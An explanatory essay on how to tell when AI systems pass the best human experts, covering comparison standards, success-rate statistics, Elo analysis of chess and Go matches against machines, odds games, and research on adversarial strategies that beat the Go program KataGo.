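# Detecting When AI Systems Pass the Best Human Experts in a Technical Field

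## What does it mean for an AI system to pass the best experts?

An AI system passes the best human experts in a technical field when it does a stated task of that field better than any of them can with the tools, time and collaborators they normally have. The *expert frontier* is the best that human experts can do under those conditions, and a *crossing* is the point at which an AI system's performance on a stated task passes that frontier. Programs passed the best human players in chess and then in Go, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis with AI in November 2026 raised the question of whether AI has passed the best mathematicians. AI forecasters, and developers and lawmakers who tie extra safeguards to a given level of ability, all assume that somebody can tell when a system has reached that level.

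It is hard to tell when an AI system has passed the best experts, because in most technical fields the experts themselves set the questions and mark the answers. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) describes how scientists judge one another. They compare a colleague's statements with their own opinions, or they rely on other scientists they have already checked this way. Both methods start from what the judge already believes. Novices have no such starting point, and Goldman traces their predicament back to Plato's *Charmides*, in which Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman was writing about people, but an AI system that had passed the leading experts would put them partly in the novice's position, because their own opinions would be in doubt wherever it disagreed with them. They would still be better placed than novices, because an expert can often follow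 and check an argument that he or she would never have found.

### Four standards

"Superhuman", the usual word for an AI system that passes the best experts, is too vague to test. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) lists four possible meanings: better than the average person, better than the average expert, better than any human, or better than humanity's entire collective ability. The choice of comparison group can greatly change the verdict. OpenAI put GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, in the 90th percentile on the American bar exam. A later reanalysis, summarised in One Useful Thing's *Superhuman?*, put it in the 69th percentile of everyone who sat the exam and the 48th percentile of those who passed.

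For a technical field, four standards cover most of what people claim, in rising order of strength:

1. The system does better than a typical expert.
2. The system does better than the best individual expert.
3. The system does better than the best team of experts working with their usual tools. This is the expert frontier.
4. The system is so far ahead that human help adds nothing, and a human–machine team (a person working with the system) does no better than the system alone.

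A system can beat a typical expert and still be far behind the best ones. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) describes the "Levels of AGI" scheme of Morris and colleagues, which grades systems by whether they perform at the 50th, 90th, or 99th percentile of skilled adults, or above everyone. In a field of 10,000 specialists, about a hundred would still outperform a system at the 99th percentile, and they may be the people whose work advances the field.

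The best individual is also hard to measure. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) consider asking a system to match the top scorer in a human sample, but note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. The median score becomes more stable as more people take the test, while the top score still depends on whether the one outstanding person in the field took it.

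A standard based on human teams shifts as their tools improve. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, seeks a standard for superintelligence that no human group could meet. Its hypothetical comparison group is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. The paper uses an early date because people get more capable as their tools improve, and if those tools include advanced AI, humans could in principle keep up with any system by using it. The same problem affects much more modest claims. Once mathematicians or programmers normally work with the AI system being tested, "the best team with its usual tools" includes that system, which can then beat the team only by meeting the fourth standard. So anyone who claims that a system has passed the best experts has to state which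 tools the humans had, and as of what date.

Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal*, an online reference entry on AI alignment, calls a system "efficient" when human advice would not improve its performance. No margin of victory guarantees this, because a system that plays far above the masters' level may still have strange weak spots where it makes moves the masters can see are wrong. Genewein and colleagues considered but rejected a similar definition, under which a system performs almost identically with or without the help of a large group of people. One of their reasons was that people would still have to direct such a system towards results that people want. That is a fair point about usefulness, but the standard is still usable if it covers only whether people can improve the system's answers, not whether they are needed to choose the questions.

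### Better in what respect?

Even with the comparison group settled, a claim can concern the best single result a system has produced, its reliability, its cost and speed, or the breadth of work it can do. A system can lead on one of these and trail on another. On RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks from AI development, the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when the budget was two hours. At 32 hours the humans outscored the agents two to one, according to figures that *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) takes from Stanford's 2025 AI Index. Whether AI had passed the experts at this work in 2025 therefore depended on the time allowed. Much stronger systems have since replaced those agents, so these figures don't show how current systems compare with experts.

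Burnell and colleagues treat speed as a separate measurement because it depends on hardware and networks as well as on how a system approaches a problem. For reliability, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separates whether an agent gets the same outcome on repeated runs, whether it takes a similar path, and whether it uses similar resources. On breadth, Burden imagines a chess program that can defeat a world champion but lose to an amateur, and asks whether it is good at chess. Beating the champion might be enough to win a trophy, but someone relying on the program against all opponents would want to know that it can lose to an amateur.

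### One success and a success rate

A single achievement can prove that a system has an ability, provided that luck is an implausible explanation. If a system produces a correct proof of a long-open problem, it can produce such a proof, however its other attempts went. One correct yes-or-no diagnosis proves very little, because the system could have guessed it. A single achievement also doesn't establish the system's *success rate* on similar problems, which is the number solved divided by the number attempted, under a stated budget.

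A system's chance of succeeding at least once in several attempts can be much higher than its chance of succeeding every time. Suppose a system succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, which evaluators call pass@k, is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance that all of them succeed is *p*ᵏ. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an agent that rebooks flights correctly 70% of the time. Over three attempts, it has about a 97% chance of at least one success and a 34.3% chance of three successes.

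Real systems show the same spread. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports a test in which models tried each of 507 business tasks twenty times. The Chinese model Kimi-K3 solved 93.89% of the tasks at least once, more than any other model. Its estimated chance of succeeding on all twenty attempts, averaged over the tasks, was 17.60%, compared with 47.53% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Which figure matters depends on whether the correct attempts can be identified. If a program can recognise a correct answer, a user can run Kimi-K3 twenty times and get a success rate close to 94%, and the failed attempts use only computing time. Without such a program, the user has to accept whichever attempt comes up or find an expert to choose.

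Failures are weaker evidence than successes. As *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out, an agent with no successes on a task gets an estimated pass@k of zero for every *k*, although its true chance of success may be higher. Twenty failures in a row are still compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a success probability of nearly 14% per attempt. That calculation also assumes a fixed set-up, and better prompts, tools or software around the model can raise the probability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that no principled method exists for telling whether testers have drawn out everything a system can do. A run of failures can therefore refute a claim about a success rate in one set-up, but it cannot show that the ability is absent.

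### Three dates

When people say that AI passed the experts in a certain year, they may mean when a system first had the ability, when public evidence of it appeared, or when the field's experts accepted it. The *recognition lag* is the time between when a system first has the ability and when experts generally accept that it does.

Nobody observes the start of that interval directly. Developers use some unreleased systems, known as internal models, and even a public system may have an ability for months before anyone gives it the right problem. The first public success therefore gives only the latest possible date for the start of the ability.

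Published research adds a further delay, so a reader who relies on journals to date a crossing will tend to date it late. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. They compared the model in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of the test, using an index that combines many benchmarks. The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind, somewhat more than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the lag was growing by about four points a year. Most papers give no test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed one 180 days before publication. Among the 746 scored papers that do give a date, the median lag falls to 3.52 points. The lag looks real, but its size is uncertain. The researchers did not rerun any tests, so they cannot tell how many conclusions a newer model would overturn. They also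 estimate that about half of the abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" in general.

People can also accept a machine as an expert too early. Goldman distinguishes objective expertise, which means knowing a substantial body of truths about a field and being able to reach new ones, from a reputation for expertise, and a machine can gain the reputation first. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined language tests on which systems had been called superhuman for outscoring humans. The humans on one of these tests were crowdworkers paid an average of $3.60 an hour.

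### Fields with and without a checker

In a *checkable domain*, a rule, a game outcome or a program can confirm a result, so nobody has to trust an expert's judgement. Burden's examples are Go, whose rules determine the winner, and Atari games, which produce a score automatically. By contrast, an expert has to supply the right answers for a test of a system that looks for breast cancer in mammograms.

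Manheim's *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* uses a thought experiment to show what goes wrong in the second kind of field. In 1970, researchers decide to measure chess programs by having grandmasters grade the moves. For decades, the grades rank the programs in roughly the right order. In the late 1990s, this stops working because the moves grandmasters favour are not always the moves that win. Ten years later, the grades are meaningless. Chess avoided this problem because programs can play one another, but most fields have no such contest.

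Manheim worries most about medicine. Suppose a system finds a cancer on a scan in which no human can see one. Human experts wrote the answer key, so the finding counts as an error, and the system's score falls because it has become better than they are. A follow-up a year later might show that the system was right, if anyone does one. The problem is worse for treatment, because doctors would reject a prescription that looked wrong to them and so would never see whether it worked.

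The argument is strong against tests that use expert opinion as the answer key, but it doesn't apply to much else. Manheim makes exceptions for competitive games and for mathematics, where a rigorous proof can be checked. The argument is also weaker when the outcome eventually becomes known, as it does for the patient with the invisible tumour, though checking against outcomes is slow and expensive. Even then, it may be unclear how large a system's lead is. Manheim counts driverless cars as superhumanly safe because they have fewer accidents, but they keep to the speed limit, so their record doesn't show whether they would still be safer than people at much higher speeds. Burden found no current evaluation method entirely satisfactory for tasks on which a system outperforms the collective efforts of humanity.

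*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that "human-level" comes with no defined comparison group, standard set of tasks or fixed budget of resources. A claim that specifies all three can be tested. For example, "This system is superhuman at mathematics," which no one can check, could become "With a day of running time and 1,000 dollars of computing, this system proves more of these fifty statements than any of these twelve specialists does in a week with their usual software." *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological ability, already asks for part of this information. It requires developers who report a *human baseline*, the measured score of a stated group of people on the same test, to give at least the time those people had and the resources they could use, since a poorly equipped or poorly motivated group makes the baseline too low.

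*MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of building financial spreadsheets, reports no human baseline, partly because there is no standard choice for how experienced the modellers should be, how long they get or whether anyone reviews their work. That is a good reason not to publish one number as *the* human level, but it does not count against a claim that states its settings. Two groups that choose different settings may reach opposite verdicts without either being wrong. Stating the settings still leaves the problem of who grades the work. For the fifty statements, a program can check each proof. If the task were fifty treatment plans, with the same care over specialists, hours and budget, somebody would still have to decide whose plans were better, and the people best placed to do so would be the specialists in the comparison.

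## How did games show that machines had passed the best players, and by how much?

In chess and Go, the rules decide who has won, so nobody has to judge whose work is better. Both games also have long records of results between people, so a program can be placed on an existing rating scale after playing a few rated opponents. The most famous contest, the 1997 match between IBM's Deep Blue computer and the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, lasted only six games, too few to show which of two closely matched opponents is stronger. It took several more years of play to establish that programs had passed the best human chess players. The size of their lead is still hard to measure, because the best humans can no longer compete with them on equal terms.

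### How Elo ratings work

An *Elo rating* is a number fitted to game results so that the difference between two players predicts the score between them. A win counts as one point, a draw as half a point and a loss as zero. If the players have ratings R_a and R_b, the first player's expected score per game is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_b − R_a)/400))

Equal ratings give an expected score of 50%. A lead of 100 rating points raises it to 64%, 200 to 76% and 400 to 91%. Conversely, a player who scores a fraction *s* of the available points has performed 400 × log₁₀(*s*/(1 − *s*)) rating points above the opposition.

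To rate a whole group at once, a statistician finds the ratings at which every player's expected total score equals their actual total. FIDE, the international chess federation, instead adjusts ratings gradually. It subtracts a player's expected score from their actual score, multiplies the difference by a constant (10 for leading players) and adds the result to the old rating. A leading player with an expected score of 0.64 who wins the game gains 3.6 points. A *performance rating* is the rating at which a player's expected total for a single event would have equaled their actual total.

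The rating system predicts results only from the differences between players' ratings. Adding 500 points to everyone in a group changes no expected score within that group, so ratings from two groups that never play each other can't be compared. The system also gives each player one number, which works only if players can be ranked in a single order of strength. No single rating can correctly predict the results of a program that beats champions but loses to a certain kind of amateur.

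### Chess from 1996 to 2006

Programs caught up with the leading players in fast chess first. In 1994 Chess Genius knocked Kasparov out of a tournament of rapid games. Two years later, Deep Blue became the first computer to win a game against a reigning champion at normal tournament pace, but Kasparov won the match 4–2. In May 1997 an upgraded Deep Blue won the rematch 3.5–2.5, with two wins, one loss and three draws. Pace still mattered in 1998, when the program Rebel 10 beat Viswanathan Anand, then second in the world, 5–3. Rebel's lead came from six fast games, and Anand won the two full-length games 1.5–0.5.

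Deep Blue scored 58.3% against Kasparov in 1997, which the formula converts to a lead of 58 Elo points, but the uncertainty is much larger than that lead. The six results (1, 1, ½, ½, ½ and 0) have a standard deviation of 0.34, and dividing by the square root of six gives a standard error of 0.14. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the average, so it runs from a score of 31% to 86%, or roughly −140 to +310 Elo points. The match result is therefore compatible with Deep Blue being clearly weaker than Kasparov or far stronger. This range is still too narrow because it treats a standard deviation estimated from six games as exact. The usual correction for small samples widens it to about −250 to +660.

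With a similar share of draws, Deep Blue would have needed to keep scoring 58% for about 65 games before the interval excluded equality. Those games were never played, because IBM turned down a rematch and dismantled the machine. Kasparov also complained that he had not seen Deep Blue's recent games, while its team could study hundreds of his, and he suspected that people had intervened during the second game. IBM denied any intervention and said that its staff had changed the program only between games, as the rules allowed.

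The table below compares the 1997 match with the other main contests played at normal tournament pace. The last column gives the chance that a machine exactly as strong as its opponents would have scored at least as well, assuming half of all games are drawn.

| Match | Machine's score | Implied Elo difference | Chance for an equal machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue–Kasparov, 1996 | 2 of 6 | −120 | 93% |
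| Deep Blue–Kasparov, 1997 | 3.5 of 6 | +58 | 39% |
| Deep Fritz–Kramnik, 2002 | 4 of 8 | 0 | 60% |
| Deep Junior–Kasparov, January 2003 | 3 of 6 | 0 | 61% |
| X3D Fritz–Kasparov, November 2003 | 2 of 4 | 0 | 64% |
| Two team matches in Bilbao, 2004 and 2005 | 16.5 of 24 | +137 | under 1% |
| Hydra–Adams, 2005 | 5.5 of 6 | +417 | 0.3% |
| Deep Fritz–Kramnik, 2006 | 4 of 6 | +120 | 19% |

The three drawn matches of 2002 and 2003 allow a firmer conclusion than the 1997 match. Programs on commercially available computers scored 9 points in 18 games against Kasparov and Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken the title from him. If the three programs count as one player, the 95% interval for the rating difference is about 110 points either side of zero, so the best programs and the two best-known champions were close to level. Kramnik had some help in 2002, because he practised for months with a copy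 of Deep Fritz and could adjourn games of more than 56 moves to analyse the position with it overnight.

Hydra, a machine with 64 processors and custom hardware, then beat Michael Adams 5.5–0.5. The margin was convincing even over six games, but Adams was seventh in the world, and critics thought he had prepared less carefully than Kasparov and Kramnik had. The 2006 match involved the reigning champion, Kramnik, but the score was much closer, and he lost one game by overlooking a checkmate on the next move. The less famous team matches in Bilbao are better evidence. Over 24 games, three leading programs faced five grandmasters, four of whom won a FIDE world title at some point in their careers. Ruslan Ponomariov beat Fritz in the second of these matches, on 21 November 2005, and no human is known to have beaten a top program under normal tournament conditions since.

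No single match establishes that chess programs had passed the best human players, but the whole run of results up to 2006 makes it clear. Manheim similarly notes that contests between programs show they did not become wildly better than the best humans until about a decade after Deep Blue.

### Go from 2015 to 2017

In Go there were fewer matches, but the results were clearer. In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Fan Hui 5–0. He was a professional and the European champion, but well below the world's best. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the previous decade, 4–1. Around the start of 2017 an improved version played 60 fast games online against leading professionals and won them all, and in May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, 3–0.

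The televised Go matches were no stronger as statistical evidence than the chess matches. Go games almost never end in draws, and a player exactly as strong as Lee would win at least four games out of five about 19% of the time, the same figure as for Deep Fritz in 2006. AlphaGo's 3–0 win over Ke Jie rules out, at the usual 5% level, only that AlphaGo was more than about 95 Elo points weaker than Ke.

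AlphaGo won all 60 games of its online run. A perfect score doesn't give a finite Elo lead, because the formula would divide by zero, but we can still estimate a minimum. If AlphaGo's chance of winning each game had been below 95.1%, it would have had less than a one in twenty chance of winning all 60. A 95.1% chance corresponds to a lead of 516 points, so AlphaGo was probably at least 500 points ahead of those professionals at the pace of those games.

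Fast play hurts people more than programs, so the gap in long games could have been smaller. But a 500-point lead could shrink considerably and still be large. Go went from the Fan Hui match to the online games in about fifteen months, whereas in chess people and programs played evenly matched games for years. People have since beaten strong Go programs by steering them into positions they misjudge, a weakness that a rating from ordinary games does not reveal.

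### Ratings without human opponents

Once programs win nearly every game, more games against people are a poor measure of how far ahead they are. A 99% score corresponds to a lead of about 800 rating points, and 99.9% to about 1,200. To tell these apart, a tester would need hundreds of games just for the human to score a few points. This loss of information when scores approach the highest a test allows is called a *ceiling effect*. Scores were already close to the ceiling when grandmaster Andrew Tang played an early version of the open-source program Leela Chess Zero on an ordinary gaming graphics card. According to Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang defends humanity against Leela Chess Zero*, Tang scored 4 points out of 44, with one win and six draws, which corresponds to a gap of 400 rating points.

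Programs still play each other constantly. Lichess, a chess website, reports that the program Stockfish beat Leela 57.5–42.5 over 100 games in the final of the 28th Top Chess Engine Championship. Stockfish's share of the points was almost the same as Deep Blue's in 1997, but this many games, half of them drawn, narrow the interval for its rating lead to about +5 to +100 points. That is enough to say that Stockfish was stronger under those conditions. Such contests also measure new programs quickly. Chessdom reports that Reckless first applied to enter the championship in August 2024, finished 22nd in one event and 8th in the next, and then reached the final.

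Volunteers combine results like these into rating lists. The lists put the best programs at around 3,600, while the highest rating any human has reached in FIDE's system is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. The two numbers are on different scales, so the difference of about 700 points is not a reliable measure of the programs' lead. Games between people and programs tied the lists to human ratings about twenty years ago, and since then the lists have been extended through a long chain of matches between programs. Each step in the chain assumes that a program that gains points against older programs would gain as many against people. That assumption fails when a new program gains by punishing mistakes that no human would have noticed. Its rating rises, but older programs already scored close to 100% against people, so its score against them is hardly any higher.

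*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024), a study of programs that play alongside weaker partners, tested a limited version of Leela that scored 59% against Stockfish 13, with a margin of error of three percentage points. The researchers combined this score with someone else's estimate of Stockfish 13's rating on the human scale to deduce a rating of about 3,050 for this version of Leela. The margin of error in the match amounts to only about 20 Elo points each way, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the estimate of Stockfish's rating.

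Ratings differ even between scales used for human players. In March 2026 a version of Leela played more than 400 blitz games (games of a few minutes) against titled players, after giving up its queen in return for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) gives Leela's performance rating on four scales: 2582 for FIDE blitz, 2614 for FIDE's normal ratings, 2860 on Lichess and 3036 on Chess.com. The 454-point spread comes entirely from the choice of scale, since all four ratings are for the same games.

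Comparing hardware gives a rougher measure of the gap. Deep Blue searched about 200 million positions a second. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, a program running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with 9.5 points out of 10 and a performance rating of 2898. It searched fewer than 20,000 positions a second, about a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's rate. A rating from ten games is an imprecise estimate, and the field was well below world-championship level.

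### Games at odds

A stronger player can make a game more even by starting with fewer pieces. If a program gives up a knight and still breaks even with a grandmaster, the value of the knight measures its lead. As recently as 2020, the program Komodo lost 5–1 at this handicap to the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon. Leela's developers then trained versions of their program especially for such games. The table gives some of the main results, with the machine's score first. "3+2" means three minutes for the game plus two seconds for each move.

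| Opponent | Machine gave up | Pace | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Navara, March 2024 | a knight | mostly 3+2 | 3–7 |
| Aleksandr Lenderman, 2024 | a knight | 15+10 | 15–3 |
| Awonder Liang, December 2024 | a knight | mostly 3+2 | 9.5–4.5 |
| Joel Benjamin, January 2025 | a knight | 60+30 | 3.5–4.5 |
| Fabiano Caruana, January 2025 | a knight | 3+2 | 8.5–0.5 |
| 17 players averaging 2166, November 2025 | a rook | 90+30 | 22–9 |
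| Jeffery Xiong, March 2026 | queen for knight | mostly 3+1 | 14–20 |

The Lenderman score comes from Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024), and the Navara and Liang scores come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). Grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who tunes the odds programs and runs them on his home computers, reported the other two knight-odds results in a forum exchange with Blass (2025), *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best blitz players in the world, did no better than Caruana's result would suggest. He lost 14–2 with an extra knight and 9.5–4.5 with an extra rook, according to Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*.

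The handicap a program can overcome depends heavily on how long the human has to think. Caruana, then second in the world, scored half a point in nine blitz games with an extra knight. Benjamin, a former American champion rated about 2470, won a match with the same advantage when he had an hour for each game. Leela's performance rating was 2321 in the rook-odds games at the Jerusalem club, where the humans had 90 minutes, and 2909 in blitz against top-50 grandmasters. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) attributes the difference mainly to people playing much better with more time. It estimates that in full-length games Leela would break even with a strong grandmaster of about 2600 at knight odds, and with an international master of about 2400 at rook odds.

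Converting these estimates into a lead requires an Elo value for each piece, and the available values are rough. A reply in Blass's *What is the biggest odds that engines will be able to beat* cites a table that values a knight at 800 Elo points and a rook at 1,250. With those values, Leela's rating is about 3,400 based on the knight-odds estimate and about 3,650 based on the rook-odds estimate. The 250-point difference is a reason to be cautious about both numbers, and the same reply notes that Elo never designed the system for such large rating gaps.

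Odds chess is also partly a separate skill. A program playing normal chess looks for the best move against the best reply, but from a losing position it has to set problems that a person is likely to get wrong. *Search-contempt* (2025), a paper on a search method for Leela, found that with the older method, more searching improved odds play only up to a point. Beyond that, the program began to play like the strongest normal engines, which are weaker at odds. Leela's matches with Navara and Liang, two grandmasters with almost identical ratings, show how much specialisation matters. In nine months, its results improved from 147 points below Navara to 130 above Liang. The main change was a network trained for odds games, so the 277-point gain does not measure how much programs improved at ordinary chess.

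Odds games show that the lead is large but don't measure it exactly. This includes the March 2026 challenge, in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight. Xiong, whose blitz rating is above 2700, was the only player to win the challenge, and he had a losing record on his first day.

Go has a more natural handicap, because weaker players have always been allowed to place extra stones on the board before the game starts. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, took two stones in a three-game match against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. He lost the first game and won the other two, the last by 11.5 points (권, 2026, *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*). Shin also had five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and had to stop calculating during his turns (羊城晚报, 2026, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*). The organisers chose the stones and the extra time to give both sides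 roughly equal chances, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026).

信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* reports that Shin began the deciding game 18.5 points ahead, with a 99% chance of winning. That lead would give a near-perfect player a 99% chance against another, but it gave the best human something closer to an even chance, and three games are too few to show how close. Results were even less regular in the faster games of April 2026, which xela (2026) collected in *Code Name*. Professionals lost the only game with three handicap stones, won the only game with four, won just one of three with five, and won both with six. More stones cannot make a player worse off, so the worse result with five stones than with four must come from chance or from differences between the players.

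### Rating the moves instead of the results

Strong programs can also be used to rate people by the moves they choose. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, developed the best-known method with Guy Haworth. A program first values the legal moves in each position. A statistical model then predicts how often a player will choose each move, given how much worse it is than the best one. Two adjustable numbers for each player represent how small a difference the player notices and how reliably the player avoids large mistakes. Regan and Haworth fitted these numbers to real games and used players with known ratings to convert the results to the Elo scale. They left out opening moves, which players often know by heart, and positions in which one side was already winning easily.

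Counting how often a person picks the program's top move would be much simpler, but it is a weak measure of skill. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) found that versions of Stockfish matched between 33% and 41% of human moves. One version matched players rated 1900 only five percentage points more often than players rated 1100. Players differ more clearly in how much their other moves worsen their position. In Jerusalem, where Kaufman had Stockfish score the human moves, nobody with an extra rook won with an accuracy below 97%, and some players lost with 90–92%.

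Regan's method can compare players who never met, because the same judge grades all their moves. He and Haworth found that players with a given rating in the 1970s and in the 2000s made moves of about the same quality, so ratings had not noticeably inflated. This helps to fix the human end of the scale. The method can't grade the strongest programs reliably, because the judge has to be stronger than the player. If a program finds a better move than the judge does, the method counts it as a mistake. Manheim's grandmasters would have had the same problem when grading the moves of programs that had overtaken them.

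### Better than people, but not perfect

Programs can be far ahead of every human without playing perfectly. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) defines solving a game as finding a strategy that guarantees the best possible result whatever the opponent does. Nobody has solved chess or full-size Go.

Checkers is the clearest case of machines passing the best players before the game was solved. Chinook, a program from the University of Alberta, took the world title in 1994 after six draws with Marion Tinsley, who withdrew because of illness. Tinsley had lost only a handful of games in four decades, so this was weak evidence that Chinook was better than he was, but it later defended the title against other leading players. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues solved the game, showing that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. They calculated the value of every position with ten or fewer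 pieces, about 39 trillion in all, and searched forward from the opening until they reached those positions.

That result limits how far ahead of people a checkers program can get. Even a perfect player cannot beat an opponent who makes no losing mistakes, and Tinsley made almost none. A small gap in match scores could therefore mean either that the machine is only slightly better or that the game leaves little room to be better. We can tell which is true in checkers because the game has been solved, but nobody knows how much the best chess programs could still improve.

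Chess has exact answers for positions with seven or fewer pieces, because endgame tables now give the result of each one with best play. In the late 1970s Ken Thompson used an early table to defend with a king and rook against a king and queen, an ending that textbooks treat as a win for the queen. Grandmaster Walter Browne bet that he could win it within the 50 moves that the rules allow, and failed at the first attempt. Deep Fritz had tables for up to five pieces in its 2006 match with Kramnik, so it could play those endings perfectly. In other positions it only had to play better than he did.

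Matches between programs can expose imperfect play even where no table exists. In engine tournaments, each pair of programs usually plays an opening twice, swapping sides for the second game. Two perfect players would always split the points equally over the two games. In the championship where it reached the final, Reckless won one such pair against Leela, so Leela must have made at least one mistake that changed a result. For Go, *Analysing KataGo* tests one of the world's strongest programs on late endgame puzzles, where most of the board is settled and a solver can work out the best play exactly.

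### Why detection was easier in games

The rules of chess are fixed, so Kasparov in 1997 and Kramnik in 2006 faced the same task, even though the machines had changed completely. But match conditions were less stable. People argued about access to past games and changes between rounds in the Deep Blue match, and the time limit, whether three minutes or two hours, could affect whether people or programs finished ahead.

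A clear result mattered most once the programs were ahead. Manheim notes that a grandmaster who plays a program cannot necessarily tell whether it is slightly or vastly stronger. The grandmaster's judgment isn't needed, because the score records the loss either way and another program can measure the difference.

It took many games to turn results into evidence, and playing that many became practical only when strong programs ran on ordinary computers. Champions still had limited time, so for many of the famous matches the estimated rating gap has an interval hundreds of points wide. Kasparov and Deep Blue played 12 games in total, while Leela's odds programs had played more than a million against people online by December 2025.

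## What could humans still do against or beside a stronger engine?

Ordinary games show how well a program does against people who play normally. They don't show how it would do against someone who had studied its weaknesses, or whether an expert could still improve its moves. They also don't show whether it wins through knowledge that experts lack or only by calculating more than they can.

### Attacking a stronger program

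In 2022, six years after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, an amateur Go player named Kellin Pelrine beat KataGo, which is even stronger than AlphaGo. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) traces the win to a blind spot that another program had found. Wang, Gleave and colleagues built that program, which they call an adversary, and describe it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). KataGo learned Go by playing against itself, while the adversary played against fixed copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's neural network on any position but had no access to the numbers inside the network. It started against early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

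The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, meaning without looking ahead. These wins were close to a technicality, because the adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Once the researchers barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, this adversary lost all 1,000 games it played.

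A second adversary exploits a much more serious weakness. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its own chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it uses 4,096 visits (the unit of search) per move. At that setting, the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games. With ten million visits per move, which take more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

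The Elo formula would rate an adversary that scores 97.3% against KataGo about 620 points above it. But amateurs beat the adversary, professionals beat amateurs, and KataGo beats professionals, so these players can't be ranked on a single scale of strength.

Pelrine, one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. On the online server KGS, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and even won after giving it nine handicap stones. With that advantage, a professional would beat practically any human or machine.

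Shin Jin-seo, the best player in the world, needed a two-stone start to beat KataGo in July 2026, and he won by protecting that advantage through sound play. An amateur who knew the right trick, by contrast, could win even after giving KataGo nine stones. *'인간이 AI 이겼다' 신진서, 카타고에 역전 우승…공식 2점 접바둑 첫 2연승* (이, 2026) describes how Shin avoided fights in the deciding game and steadily built up territory. In the previous game, 羊城晚报 reports, he chose a long, well-known opening sequence because it settled much of the board early, which left KataGo less room to catch up.

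### Average-case and worst-case strength

A program's *average-case strength* is its mean expected score against a stated population of opponents. Its *worst-case strength* is its lowest expected score against any opponent the rules allow.

Matches estimate an engine's average performance, while a successful attack puts an upper limit on its worst-case performance. An adversary that wins 97.3% of its games against KataGo shows that KataGo's worst-case score is at most 2.7%. A failed attack doesn't set a lower limit, because someone else may find a better attack. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals used it for analysis, yet Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before they did.

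KataGo still plays better than any professional in normal games, but humans can beat it by using the attack. Go programs had nevertheless passed the best human players, who did not have this attack when AlphaGo beat them. Finding it took about 2,200 days' worth of computing on one graphics processor. Now that the method is public, experts can use it, so a claim that a program beats *every* opponent has to name the program's version.

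The comparison with people was uneven in one way, because the adversary trained on a vast number of games against an opponent that never learned from its defeats, and no human champion has faced anything similar. Perhaps champions would have blind spots too. But the uneven comparison doesn't fully excuse KataGo's losses, because people can easily explain to a novice how to defend the ring of stones.

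*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested whether KataGo could learn the same defence. KataGo's developers had already started a small share of its training games from positions with the attack under way. This worked against the original adversary, but further training produced new adversaries that beat KataGo again. Tseng and colleagues then tried nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to train against each other. They also trained a new program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's type. The table combines their results with those of Wang and colleagues.

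| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest KataGo of 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| The same version | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo of May 2023, with some training against the attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo of December 2023, with more of it | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
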